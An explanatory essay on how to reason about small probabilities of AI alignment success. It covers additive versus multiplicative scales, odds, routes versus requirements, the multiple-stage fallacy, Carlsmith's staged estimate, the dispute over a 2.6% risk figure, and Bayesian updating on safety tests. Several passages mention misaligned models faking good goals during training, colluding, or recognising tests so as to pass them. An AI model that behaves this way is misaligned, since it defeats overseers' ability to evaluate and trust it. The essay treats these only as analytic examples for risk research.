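# Adding or multiplying small probabilities of alignment success

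## What it means to improve a small chance of success

AI alignment is the study of how to give AI systems goals or values that match those of humans. Researchers disagree widely about whether this work will succeed before companies build AI systems that can outsmart people. Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist who moved into alignment research, puts humanity's chance of long-term survival at around 50% and thinks anyone with a very high or very low figure is too confident. Some pessimists give current methods about a 1% chance of working. Whichever figure people start from, they also need to estimate how much a new technique, a favourable experiment or ten more years of research would help.

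"It improves our chances by 25%" can mean that a 1% chance becomes 1.25%, or that it becomes 26%. The difference can determine whether delaying advanced AI would save more lives than it loses. *Guys I might be an e/acc*, an online essay whose title alludes to the movement for faster technological progress, bases its rough calculation on the roughly 60 million people who die each year. If, as an extreme case, a well-behaved advanced AI would end all those deaths, a ten-year delay would lose 600 million lives. Raising the survival chance of eight billion people from 1% to 1.25% would save 20 million lives on average, far fewer than the delay would lose, while raising it to 26% would save two billion.

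### A dispute about ten years

An advocate of a ten-year pause in AI development supposes that it would improve humanity's odds of survival by 25%. A pessimist agrees that more time would help, but gives humanity only a 1% chance without it, when the world would rely on current methods and humans would supervise the systems as they grow. With the extra time, researchers might design a system that has the right goals before anyone switches it on, and the pessimist gives that a 50% chance. The pessimist calls the difference an improvement of about 5000%, suspects that the advocate was adding 25 percentage points to the baseline, and considers adding a bad habit when thinking about probabilities.

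The advocate accepts the general point but makes an exception for this case. The advocate says the field has done so little work on alignment that ten more years might add a fixed 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Nobody knows the true figure, but 1% would become 26%, and 50% would become 75%.

Raising a probability from 1% to 50% adds 49 percentage points and also multiplies it by 50. No fact about AI decides between these descriptions, so someone who adds and someone who multiplies can both be consistent. A real disagreement begins when someone applies the size of the improvement from one starting point to another. Understanding that disagreement requires specifying the event and the scale on which its probability changes.

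### Success at what

The advocate spoke of survival and the pessimist spoke of a method working, which are different events. Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, separates technical alignment, in which the system has the goal its builders intended, from societal alignment, in which the people who control such systems avoid power struggles and other disastrous mistakes. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.) He thinks technical alignment will probably work, but he gives survival no better than even odds because he thinks the most likely outcome is technical success followed by societal failure.

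From here on, alignment success means that AI systems more capable than humans pursue the goals their developers intended, and continue to do so as they learn and improve. Estimating survival also requires a judgement about what people will do with such systems. For the sake of the arithmetic, this report treats all the figures in the dispute as probabilities of alignment success in this technical sense.

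### The scales

A probability is a number between 0 and 1, or 0% and 100%, that expresses how strongly someone expects an event. Nobody can run the arrival of advanced AI a hundred times and count the successes, so a probability of alignment success is a degree of belief. Such a belief can still be better or worse founded. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, about one in a hundred of the events they give a 1% chance happens. But nobody has a record of forecasts on events comparable to alignment success, so this calibration can't be checked.

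Write *p*₀ for the baseline, the probability of success before the improvement counts, and *p*₁ for the probability afterwards. The simplest measure of the change is the difference,

*p*₁ − *p*₀,

in percentage points. From 1% to 26% is 25 percentage points. The success ratio divides the new probability by the old one:

success ratio = *p*₁ / *p*₀.

From 1% to 26% the success ratio is 26. A percentage increase is the success ratio minus one, times a hundred, so this same change is an increase of 2,500%. One can also look at the change from the side of failure, as people do when they quote a "p(doom)", their probability of catastrophe:

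failure ratio = (1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀).

Here the probability of success rises 26-fold, from 1% to 26%, but the probability of failure falls by only about a quarter, from 99% to 74%. The failure ratio is therefore about 0.75.

Odds compare success with failure directly:

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*).

A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. To return from odds to a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds. The odds ratio is the new odds divided by the old odds, and it ties the other two ratios together:

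odds ratio = success ratio / failure ratio.

This follows from writing out both odds and regrouping the terms. It also explains why people who deal only with small probabilities rarely notice the difference between multiplying a probability and multiplying the odds. If success is improbable both before and after the improvement, failure is close to certain both times, so the failure ratio is close to 1 and the odds ratio nearly equals the success ratio. The two ratios differ noticeably once the new probability is large. When the probability rises from 1% to 26%, for example, the success ratio is 26 and the odds ratio is about 35.

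Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so multiplying the odds by a given number adds the same constant to the log-odds, whatever the baseline. With natural logarithms, the log-odds are about −4.6 at 1%, 0 at 50%, and about 4.6 at 99%. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and adding one bit doubles the odds. This raises a probability of 1% to just under 2%, and one of 50% to about 67%.

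"Additive" is therefore ambiguous unless one says what quantity it refers to. Adding to log-odds, for example, multiplies the odds. If an action "adds 0.00001" to a 1% chance of success, the probability rises about a hundred times more when the 0.00001 is added to the probability itself than when it is added to the natural log-odds.

The changes in the dispute, together with the small reading of "25%", come out as follows.

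| Change | Percentage points | Success ratio | Failure ratio | Odds ratio | Gain in log-odds (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 1.25% | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.997 | 1.25 | 0.23 |
| 1% to 26% | 25 | 26 | 0.75 | 34.8 | 3.55 |
| 1% to 50% | 49 | 50 | 0.51 | 99 | 4.60 |
| 50% to 75% | 25 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 3 | 1.10 |

The pessimist's "5000%" is imprecise. Fifty per cent is 5,000% of one per cent, but going from 1% to 50% is an increase of 4,900%. If "odds" had its technical meaning in "improving our odds", the increase would be 9,800%, because the odds go from 1:99 to 1:1, a ratio of 99. Saying 5,000% instead of 4,900% is harmless, but mistaking an odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities can be quite misleading. Someone who hears "99 times" and multiplies 1% by 99 gets 99%, when the pessimist meant 50%.

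Both of the advocate's examples are gains of 25 percentage points, but they differ on other scales. Going from 1% to 26% multiplies the odds of success by about 35 (about 5.1 bits), while going from 50% to 75% multiplies them by 3 (about 1.6 bits). The order reverses when the gains are measured by how much of the remaining chance of failure they remove, because the step from 50% to 75% removes half of it and the step from 1% to 26% removes only about a quarter. Which improvement is greater therefore depends on the scale, and a claim that ten years would do "the same" for an optimist's baseline as for a pessimist's has no definite meaning until its author specifies a scale.

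### What "25%" can mean

In everyday English, "odds" and "chances" can both mean probability, and "per cent" can mean either a share of the baseline or percentage points. A claim to improve the odds of success by 25% therefore has at least four readings. The table applies each to three baselines. *Guys I might be an e/acc* assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe without a pause, which corresponds to the highest baseline, 90%, if every other outcome counts as a success.

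| Reading of "25%" | From 1% | From 50% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 25 percentage points | 26% | 75% | impossible |
| Multiply the probability of success by 1.25 | 1.25% | 62.5% | impossible |
| Multiply the odds by 1.25 | 1.247% | 55.6% | 91.8% |
| Cut the probability of failure by a quarter | 25.75% | 62.5% | 92.5% |

At a baseline of 1%, the readings fall into two groups. Adding points or cutting failure raises the chance to about 26%, while multiplying the probability or the odds raises it only to about 1.25%. A listener who knows that the speaker is a pessimist only has to find out which group the speaker meant. At 50%, multiplying the probability gives exactly the same result as cutting failure, and adding points gives the highest result. At 90%, adding 25 points gives 115% and multiplying by 1.25 gives 112.5%, both of which are impossible, so an optimist who hears the pause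 advocate's claim has to read it as cutting failure or multiplying the odds, or else reject it.

The table also suggests a remedy, which is to give the probabilities before and after the change. *Guys I might be an e/acc* lists among its assumptions the chance of catastrophe without a pause and the chance with one, so a reader can work out the change on any scale and replace either guess. The pessimist's "1% without the time, 50% with it" also gives both figures, so the loose "5000%" beside them does no harm.

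Technical writing about AI risk can cause the same confusion. *Dissolving AI Risk*, an analysis of how uncertainty affects forecasts of AI catastrophe, took the geometric mean of odds but stated this only in a footnote. One reader saw "geometric mean" near "probability" and assumed that the analysis had averaged probabilities. The reader complained, and the author revised the wording. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. For estimates of 1% and 50%, the geometric mean of the probabilities is about 7.1%, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 9.1%. The gap is modest here, but a reader who tries to reproduce the result on the wrong scale will get a different number without knowing why.

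### Three questions inside one dispute

Specifying the scale clarifies what the advocate and the pessimist are claiming. It doesn't determine whether to add or multiply the probabilities, partly because their short argument contains three problems that require different arithmetic.

One of them is how to combine separate chances. The pessimist gives a 1% chance to supervising systems built by current methods, and a 50% chance to designing a system whose goals are right from the start. A world that takes the extra ten years could still fall back on supervision if the more ambitious design failed. Its total chance of success might then be 50%, 51% or something in between, depending on how the two plans relate to each other. A similar problem arises when several conditions must all hold. On Herd's account, survival needs both technical alignment and sensible behaviour by the people in charge,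 so the calculation has to combine a figure for each.

A pause changes what researchers will have time to do, whereas new evidence changes what someone ought to believe about a situation that may have stayed the same. In a later essay, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd reports that he had come to think it less easy to align an AI by making it follow instructions, and more likely that developers would try. His probability that developers would attempt the method therefore rose, while his probability that it would work if they did fell. He doesn't say by how much, so a reader who began with a different estimate learns which way to revise it but has to decide how far.

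The advocate's exception raises the remaining problem of how the size of an improvement depends on the baseline. The claim that ten years would turn 1% into 26% or 50% into 75% assumes that research adds the same number of percentage points whatever the starting point, which is true only under particular conditions. The advocate defends this assumption on the ground that the field has barely begun. *How hard a problem is alignment* roughly estimates that the work might be 10% done, based mostly on the progress of about the last five years. But that doesn't imply a 10% chance of success, which can't be worked out without a model of how fast the rest will go and how long researchers will have. A field that is 10% done could be nearly certain to finish if it had a century but have almost no chance if it had only a year.

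## Combining separate chances: alternative routes and joint requirements

Either of the pessimist's two plans, the new design (50%) or supervision (1%), would be enough to align advanced AI, so each is a route to success. Each plan also has requirements, which are conditions that must all hold for it to work. Researchers have to find a sound design, for example, and developers have to adopt it. Routes and requirements call for different arithmetic, and a realistic estimate usually contains both. The calculation goes as follows:

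1. List the routes.
2. List the requirements of each route.
3. Within each route, multiply the probabilities of the requirements, estimating each one on the assumption that the earlier ones hold.
4. Across routes, multiply the probabilities of failure and subtract the result from 1.

To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose supervision works if people notice misbehaviour (50%), know how to correct it (40%) and the correction survives further learning (10%). Multiplying these gives a 2% chance of success. Suppose the other route works if researchers find a sound design (30%) and developers adopt it (20%), which gives 6%. The probability that both fail is 0.98 × 0.94, or about 92.1%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 7.9%.

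### Why small separate chances nearly add

Write *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ for the chances of the separate routes. Alignment fails only if every route fails. If the routes are independent, meaning that the failure of one leaves the chances of the others unchanged, the probability that they all fail is the product of their failure probabilities. The chance that at least one succeeds, which probability theorists call the union, is whatever remains:

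union = 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)…(1 − *r*ₙ).

For two routes, this multiplies out to *r*₁ + *r*₂ − *r*₁*r*₂. The subtracted term is the chance that both routes work, which a plain sum counts twice.

When the chances are small, the overlap is much smaller. Two independent routes at 2% both work in only 0.04% of worlds. Five such routes sum to 10%, and they contain ten pairs, so the overlaps between pairs come to about 0.4 percentage points. The exact chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. Someone who adds the five chances makes an error far smaller than the uncertainty in any of them. But adding fails for large chances. Five independent routes at 30% sum to 150%, while the chance that at least one works is 83%.

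The chance that at least one of the pessimist's two plans works depends on how much their successes overlap. If supervision could work only in worlds where the design fails, the chances add to 51%. If the plans are independent, the total is 50.5%. If supervision could work only in worlds where the design would also work, it adds nothing and the total stays at 50%. The assumption makes little difference here because one plan is much more likely to work than the other.

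### Why requirements multiply

If a route has requirements with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*ₙ, and these are independent, its chance of success is

*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ.

A plan with five requirements, each 60% likely to be met, has a 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, chance of success. That is lower than the 9.6% chance that at least one of five independent 2% long shots succeeds. People who judge such a plan by its typical step, or even by its weakest one, will greatly overrate it.

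One can break Google's April 2025 safety plan into at least eight conditions. If the plan needed all of them and each had an independent 90% chance of being met, it would have a 43% chance of working. Some conditions are easier to meet because there is more than one way to meet them. For example, the plan relies on an early AI system to help align later ones, which can work if developers align the helper, if they can easily spot its misbehaviour, or if it doesn't need to be aligned at all. Google also proposes two lines of defence: training the model not to pursue bad goals, and limiting the damage if it does.

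Adding alternatives like these can improve a plan more than refining its steps. Suppose three measures each depend on a different condition, and each condition has an independent 50% chance of being true. A plan that needs all three measures to work succeeds 12.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% if it needs only one.

### Where an improvement counts most

Let *P* be the probability that all of a route's requirements hold, and *q* the probability of one of them. Raising *q* by an amount *d*, with the other requirements unchanged, raises *P* by *d* × *P* / *q*. The same increase therefore raises *P* most when it is made to the least likely requirement. Requirements at 90%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 20% have a product of 7.8%, the same as five requirements at 60%. Adding ten percentage points to the 20% requirement raises the product to 11.7%. Adding ten points to one of the 90% requirements makes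 it certain but raises the product only to 8.6%.

Weak requirements aren't always the best ones to spend money on, because raising their probability by ten percentage points may cost far more than raising that of stronger ones. But a researcher who improves a step that would have worked anyway should expect little change in the overall probability of success.

When several independent routes are all weak, a fixed gain in any one of them raises the total chance of success by about the same amount. With five 2% routes, raising any one to 3% raises the chance that at least one works by 0.92 points. The choice of route matters noticeably only when one is already strong. Adding ten points to the pessimist's 1% for supervision would raise the total from 50.5% to 55.5%, because the design would already have succeeded in half of the worlds where supervision now works. Adding them to the design's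 50% would raise the total to 60.4%. A fixed gain therefore helps most when added to the strongest route if any one route is enough, but to the weakest requirement if all are needed.

To tell whether an advance adds or multiplies, one can start by asking whether it opens a new route or strengthens a requirement of an existing one. Suppose a tool for inspecting a model's internals raises the chance that people notice misbehaviour from 50% to 75%. This multiplies the supervision route's chance of success by 1.5, whatever the chances of meeting the other requirements, so 2% becomes 3% and 20% would become 30%. A new independent route with a 2% chance instead adds almost 2 percentage points to any small baseline.

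### Routes that succeed or fail together

Routes to alignment are seldom independent, because their chances all depend on how hard the underlying problem is, which nobody knows. Suppose that alignment is easy in 10% of possible worlds, and that each of five routes has a 20% chance of working in an easy world and none in a hard one. Each route then has a 2% chance overall. In an easy world, the chance that at least one of the five works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, so the overall chance of success is 6.7%, compared with 9.6% if the routes were independent.

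More routes of the same kind can't raise the total above 10%, since none of them helps if alignment is hard. Twenty would bring it to 9.9%. Alignment being easy is therefore a requirement that all the routes share. Developers' willingness to use a safe method can be another. If five methods each have a 10% chance of working once developers adopt them, and developers adopt safe methods in only 20% of worlds, the total is 8.2%. It would double if developers adopted them in 40% of worlds.

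Dependence also affects which new route is worth most. A sixth route that works 40% of the time in easy worlds and never in hard ones has a 4% chance overall, but it adds only 1.3 points to the 6.7%. A route with a 2% chance in every world adds 1.9 points, even though it is half as likely to work.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether existing alignment techniques would fail together. They start from defence in depth, the practice of stacking protections so that one can hold when another fails. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, and disaster requires all ten to fail, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion if the failures are independent. If the techniques always fail together, it is 10%. A 1% chance of a flaw that defeats all ten would keep the chance of disaster at 1% or more, at least a hundred million times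 the figure for independent failures.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. They considered each pair in turn and argued from published findings and from the way each technique works. The techniques were:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers
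- a version of RLHF in which an AI supplies the judgements
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model
- debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge
- representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs and uses the results to train a stronger one
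- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals

The failure modes range from technical problems to economic ones. A model might pretend during training to have the right goals, good behaviour in training might not carry over to new situations, or training on a narrow task might make a model misbehave broadly. Several AIs might collude, abilities might advance in a sudden jump, or judging an answer might be hardly easier than producing one. Developers might also refuse to pay for safety.

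RLHF, its AI-feedback version and weak-to-strong generalisation share almost all their failure modes. Dung and Mai attribute this to the techniques' shared reliance on the same standard training process and on the assumption that judging a task is easier than doing it. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better and might together guard against almost every failure mode on the list, if developers can combine them. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest failure modes, but both would be costly to adopt. Every technique except Scientist AI is vulnerable to bad generalisation from training.

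Dung and Mai call this analysis exploratory, and it relies on arguments rather than measurements. Their entries record whether a technique is vulnerable, not how likely it is to fail, so they can't be used to calculate the probability that at least one technique works. Two techniques that are both vulnerable to deception might also fail at different levels of it. The comparison is still a good reason not to count the three techniques built on standard training as three independent routes. An estimator would do better to treat them as one route with some variations, and to look for additional routes that fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai likewise recommend that research often favour a technique with unusual failure modes over a more reliable one that shares its failure modes with the rest.

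### Requirements that hold together

Dependence lowers the chance that at least one route works, but it raises the chance that all of a route's requirements hold. Suppose each of five requirements has a 90% chance in half of possible worlds, perhaps because governments and developers are competent there, and a 30% chance in the other half. Each requirement then has a 60% chance on average. The chance that all five hold is 59% in the good half and 0.2% in the bad half, or about 30% overall. This is almost four times the 7.8% chance if the requirements were independent.

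| Structure | Independent | Partly dependent, as in the examples | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five routes at 2%, any one enough | 9.6% | 6.7% | 2% |
| Five requirements at 60%, all needed | 7.8% | 29.6% | 60% |

The same cause explains both rows. When events tend to happen together, their successes are concentrated in fewer possible worlds. This lowers the overall chance of success if any one event would be enough, but raises it if all of them are needed.

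The product rule remains exact for dependent requirements if each probability is conditional on the earlier requirements holding:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A holds) × P(C if A and B hold).

In the example, the first requirement has a 60% chance of holding. If it holds, the world is probably one of the good ones, so the chance of the second rises to 75%. The remaining three have chances of 84%, 88% and 89%, each assuming the earlier ones hold. Multiplying the five figures gives the correct 30%. Using 60% for all five assumes that even four successes in a row are no evidence about what kind of world this is.

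Requirements can share a cause other than a single fact about the world. For example, discoveries that researchers must all make before a deadline are linked through the time available. Requirements can also be linked only through the estimator's own uncertainty. Someone unsure whether a whole way of thinking about AI is sound should trust its predictions about later steps more if the early steps go as it predicts.

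### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a common misuse of the product rule. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains his argument with an example. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and so at most about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%.

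The low initial estimate may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. Silver more likely went wrong in the later stages. If Trump had already passed four stages, he would have been a much stronger candidate than Silver believed in August, so his chances at the last two should have been well above 50%. Silver knew about conditional probabilities, but Yudkowsky argues that people find it hard to imagine a surprising success and then revise their other beliefs as much as they would if it had really happened.

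Other habits push the product down too. People avoid extreme probabilities, so someone may give 90% to each of twenty stages that should get 99%, which lowers the overall probability from 82% to 12%. A sceptic has a motive to list more stages. Some listed stages may also be unnecessary. For example, Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the contested convention that Silver had listed as the sixth.

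Yudkowsky calls estimating in stages "a doomed methodology" and concludes that people shouldn't do it at all, which goes further than his evidence. The product rule is a theorem, and some events do need many things to happen. His examples show that the probabilities people multiply are often wrong in a predictable direction, which is a reason to check them and to compare the result with an estimate that uses fewer stages.

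### Carlsmith's staged estimate of AI risk

The best-known staged estimate in the field is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith divided one path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
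|---|---|---|
| Developers become able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform people at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building attractive ones that do | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
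| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises to estimate the chance of catastrophe, so if he committed the multiple-stage fallacy, his estimate was too low. He knew of this danger and checked the estimate in several ways. One version of the argument had only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gave about 5%. In other versions, he estimated how likely people were to avoid each problem. He didn't claim that the agreement between versions proved much, because he had deliberately kept his figures consistent and was used to thinking in six premises. He also noted that catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and would have added a percentage point or two for that.

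Carlsmith described his figures as unstable. His total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high guesses for each premise. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* describes how its author first calculated a risk of about 37.5% from 11 claims, thought this far too high and lowered it to 3.38%, then raised it to 17.42% a year later. Multiplying many uncertain numbers can hide how much the result depends on judgements made before and after.

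Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, gave 85%, 95% and 95% for the three-premise version, which multiply to 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he attributes most of the gap to disagreements about AI itself, such as how hard alignment is. He also objects to the method, because people who give every stage about 50% will reach 12.5% with three stages and about 1.5% with six, whatever the subject. He adds that if the first stages someone listed in advance do happen, the thinking behind the list was probably right, so the later stages deserve much higher probabilities.

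In his replies to Soares's comments, Carlsmith accepted much of this and named possible links between his premises, such as very fast AI progress or general incompetence in governments and companies. But he saw no obvious real-world link between how easy alignment is and when advanced AI arrives. He also thought that three premises were close to the minimum: advanced AI has to arrive, alignment has to be hard, and people have to fail at it. He thought a reasonable person could be unsure about each for different reasons.

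The wording of the question may matter as well as the number of stages. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* argues that Carlsmith's breakdown treats the task as avoiding a catastrophe, when people have to reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. The review suggests that this framing leads readers to underestimate the risk. Explaining how a disaster could happen and explaining how humanity becomes safe require different chains of events, and either chain looks improbable once it has enough links.

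### The dispute over a 2.6% estimate

A recent argument about a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows routes and requirements in a single calculation. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, estimates a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. He considers five things that could prevent it and gives each a probability on the assumption that the others haven't worked:

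- nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%)
- ordinary training is enough to align them (70%)
- better alignment methods succeed where ordinary training fails (70%)
- a frightening near miss leads people to shut the technology down (60%)
- the AI proves unable to defeat humanity (20%)

Catastrophe requires all five to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Survival requires only one of them to succeed, so its probability is the remaining 97.4%. A commenter under *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to the essay, pointed out that if catastrophe needs many things to happen, preventing any one of them is enough for survival. The same estimate can therefore be described as a set of joint requirements for catastrophe or a set of alternative routes to survival.

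Only two of the five routes count as alignment success in the technical sense. The other three are ways to survive without technical success. If people build such systems, the estimate gives a 91% chance (1 − 0.3 × 0.3) that ordinary or improved methods align them.

Yudkowsky's allies thought this reasoning committed the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog answered that he had explicitly conditioned each stage on the failure of the others. He added that people also make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, when they find a detailed story convincing and don't multiply the chances of its parts. He thinks Silver's case was different, because a candidate who has passed several stages will probably pass the rest, whereas an AI that escapes one safeguard might still be stopped by another.

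In the reply, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful, but argues that the stages weren't actually conditional, even though they were described that way. Bentham's Bulldog lists training the AI's drives by reinforcement learning as one reason to expect better methods to work, but by that stage the calculation already assumes that such training failed. Harms suggests merging the two alignment stages into one at 91%, so that the same evidence can't be counted twice.

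If ordinary training fails, alignment is probably harder than optimists believed, and better methods might then have a 30% chance of success instead of 70%. With the other figures unchanged, correcting for this double counting lowers the chance of alignment success from 91% to 79% and raises the risk of catastrophe from 2.6% to 6%. Merging the stages prevents double counting only if the estimator then makes a new estimate for the combined stage. Keeping the 91% would preserve any error in the original figures.

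Harms also finds several requirements within a single route. For a near miss to save humanity, the AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. If each has an 80% chance, multiplying the five gives 33%, rather than the original 60%. Using 33% in the original calculation raises the risk to 4.4%, and also using the 30% for better methods raises it to about 10%. But multiplying treats the five requirements as independent, which is the mistake that Harms's own side warns against. A world that notices the danger and unites against it is probably also more likely to enforce a ban, so the chance that a near miss saves humanity may well be higher than 33%.

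Harms would use only two stages: people might not build such systems, and if they do, things might still turn out well. This removes many chances for error, but the second stage requires a single judgement about everything that could make things go well, and that judgement can contain as many unnoticed mistakes as a longer list. A commenter under *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* fairly defends staged estimates by noting that their pitfalls don't make long conjunctions likely. For example, winning the lottery and being struck by lightning is still improbable. The dispute is therefore about the conditional probabilities, above all how likely better alignment methods are to work if ordinary ones have failed.

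### When alignment success is the product

Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog multiply the probabilities of the steps leading to catastrophe, so the multiple-stage fallacy would make them too optimistic, whereas it would make someone who multiplies the requirements for success too pessimistic. Listing seven requirements and giving each about a 50% chance yields roughly a 1% chance of alignment. In Harms's example, humanity must survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, and giving each year a 99% chance of survival results in a 63% chance of catastrophe. This calculation can mislead if someone repeats 99% for distant years without considering what surviving the earlier ones would reveal.

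Soares recommends comparing a list of conditions that must all hold for catastrophe with a list that must all hold for survival, instead of only shortening the first list. He gave three conditions for humanity to survive until 2070, but Carlsmith objected that survival didn't strictly need all three. Advanced AI might arrive within 20 years and still turn out well, and a research community that wasn't very competent might solve an easy version of the problem. Anyone making a very low estimate of alignment success should likewise ask, for each requirement, whether success would still be possible without it, and if so, add that route to the estimate.

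TFD, in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, describes a mirror image of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people overestimate the separate chances in a list of alternatives and so make the total too high. Suppose ten research programmes each have an independent 1% chance of solving alignment. The chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6%. Someone who is reluctant to go below 5% for any serious programme will get 40%, and if the programmes share failure modes, even 9.6% is too high. TFD notes that people rarely write out such calculations. They say only that there are many ways to succeed, which makes the overestimate harder to find than a bad number in a list of stages.

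## Revising a small probability on weak evidence and conflicting opinions

Opening a new route or strengthening a requirement changes the chance that alignment will succeed. A test result leaves the world as it was and changes only what people should believe about it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the revision. It is simplest in terms of odds:

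new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if alignment is going to succeed, divided by the probability of seeing it if alignment is going to fail. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 provides one bit, which raises one person's estimate of success from 1% to about 2% and another's from 50% to about 67%. The first estimate rises by one percentage point and the second by 17, although both people learned the same thing and reasoned correctly from it.

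### How much a test result can show

Suppose developers put a new model through a safety test. The model has a 90% chance of passing if alignment is going to succeed and a 60% chance if alignment is going to fail, because a model with the wrong goals can still behave well during a test. Passing the test has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (90% / 60%), so it raises a 1% probability of success to about 1.5%. Failing it has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 (10% / 40%), so it lowers a 1% probability to about 0.25%.

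Before the test, someone with a 1% baseline should put the chance of a pass at about 60%. Their estimates after a pass and after a failure, weighted by the probability of each result, average to exactly 1%. This holds for any test, so nobody can expect the evidence from a planned experiment to raise their estimate. If developers use the results to repair the model, the experiment can also raise the real chance of success, but that gain should be counted under the requirements it strengthens.

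Raising the probability of success from 1% to 26% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 35. Even if aligned models always passed a test, misaligned models would have to pass it less than 3% of the time for a pass to be evidence this strong. If misaligned models pass 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is at most about 1.7. Evidence with a ratio of 35 would also raise a 50% baseline to 97%, so the pause advocate's two examples, 1% to 26% and 50% to 75%, can't both describe the effect of one piece of evidence. Evidence that raises 50% to 75% has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises 1% only to 2.9%.

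### Evidence that repeats itself

Weak evidence can add up to strong evidence if there is enough of it and the pieces are independent. Independence here means that one result would not help someone who already knew whether alignment would succeed to predict another. The likelihood ratios then multiply. Five independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, have a combined ratio of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which raises a probability of 1% to 7.1%. Nine such results would raise it to about 28%.

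If the five results all repeat one observation, such as five articles about the same experiment, the combined likelihood ratio is still 1.5 and the probability reaches only 1.5%. Most real evidence falls between these extremes. As with dependent requirements, we can still multiply the likelihood ratios, but we have to calculate each one assuming the earlier results.

Repeating the same safety test can soon stop adding much evidence. Suppose the 60% pass rate in failing worlds is an average. In half of those worlds the model recognises that it is being tested and passes 90% of the time, as an aligned model would. In the other half it passes only 30% of the time. The first pass still has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Five passes have a probability of 59% if alignment will succeed and about 30% if it will fail, so their combined ratio is just under 2. They raise a 1% probability of success to about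 2%, well short of the 7.1% that five independent passes would give. Further passes would add almost nothing, because the first five have almost ruled out models that can't recognise the test, and more passes can't distinguish models that can recognise it from aligned ones. Only a different kind of test could raise the ratio much above 2.

### Doubt about the model

The calculation so far assumes that the estimator knows what kinds of world are possible and how likely each result is in each of them. People are often unsure of this, and have several models of the problem that give very different answers. Suppose someone is 95% confident in a model on which alignment has a 0.1% chance, and gives the remaining 5% to a model on which it has a 30% chance. The overall probability is a mixture, the average of the models' answers weighted by confidence in each:

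0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 30% = 0.095% + 1.5% ≈ 1.6%.

Adding is exact here because the two models can't both be right, so there is no overlap to subtract. The model that the estimator considers unlikely accounts for 94% of the total. Changing the favoured model's figure from one in a thousand to one in a million would lower the total only to 1.5%, while raising confidence in the other model from 5% to 10% would almost double it, to 3.1%. Someone with this mixture of beliefs should therefore spend little effort refining the pessimistic calculation and much more checking whether it is the right one to use.

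Suppose new evidence is twice as probable on the second model as on the first. Bayes' rule multiplies the second model's odds by two, from 5:95 to 10:95. Rescaling the weights to sum to one gives the second model 9.5%, and adding the two models' weighted probabilities of success gives a total of 2.9%. Doubling the overall odds of success instead would give 3.1%, a small error. With evidence of 20 to 1, however, the correct total is 15.4%, while multiplying the overall odds by 20 gives 24.5%. No amount of evidence for the second model can raise the total above 30%, because that is the probability of success if the second model is certainly true.

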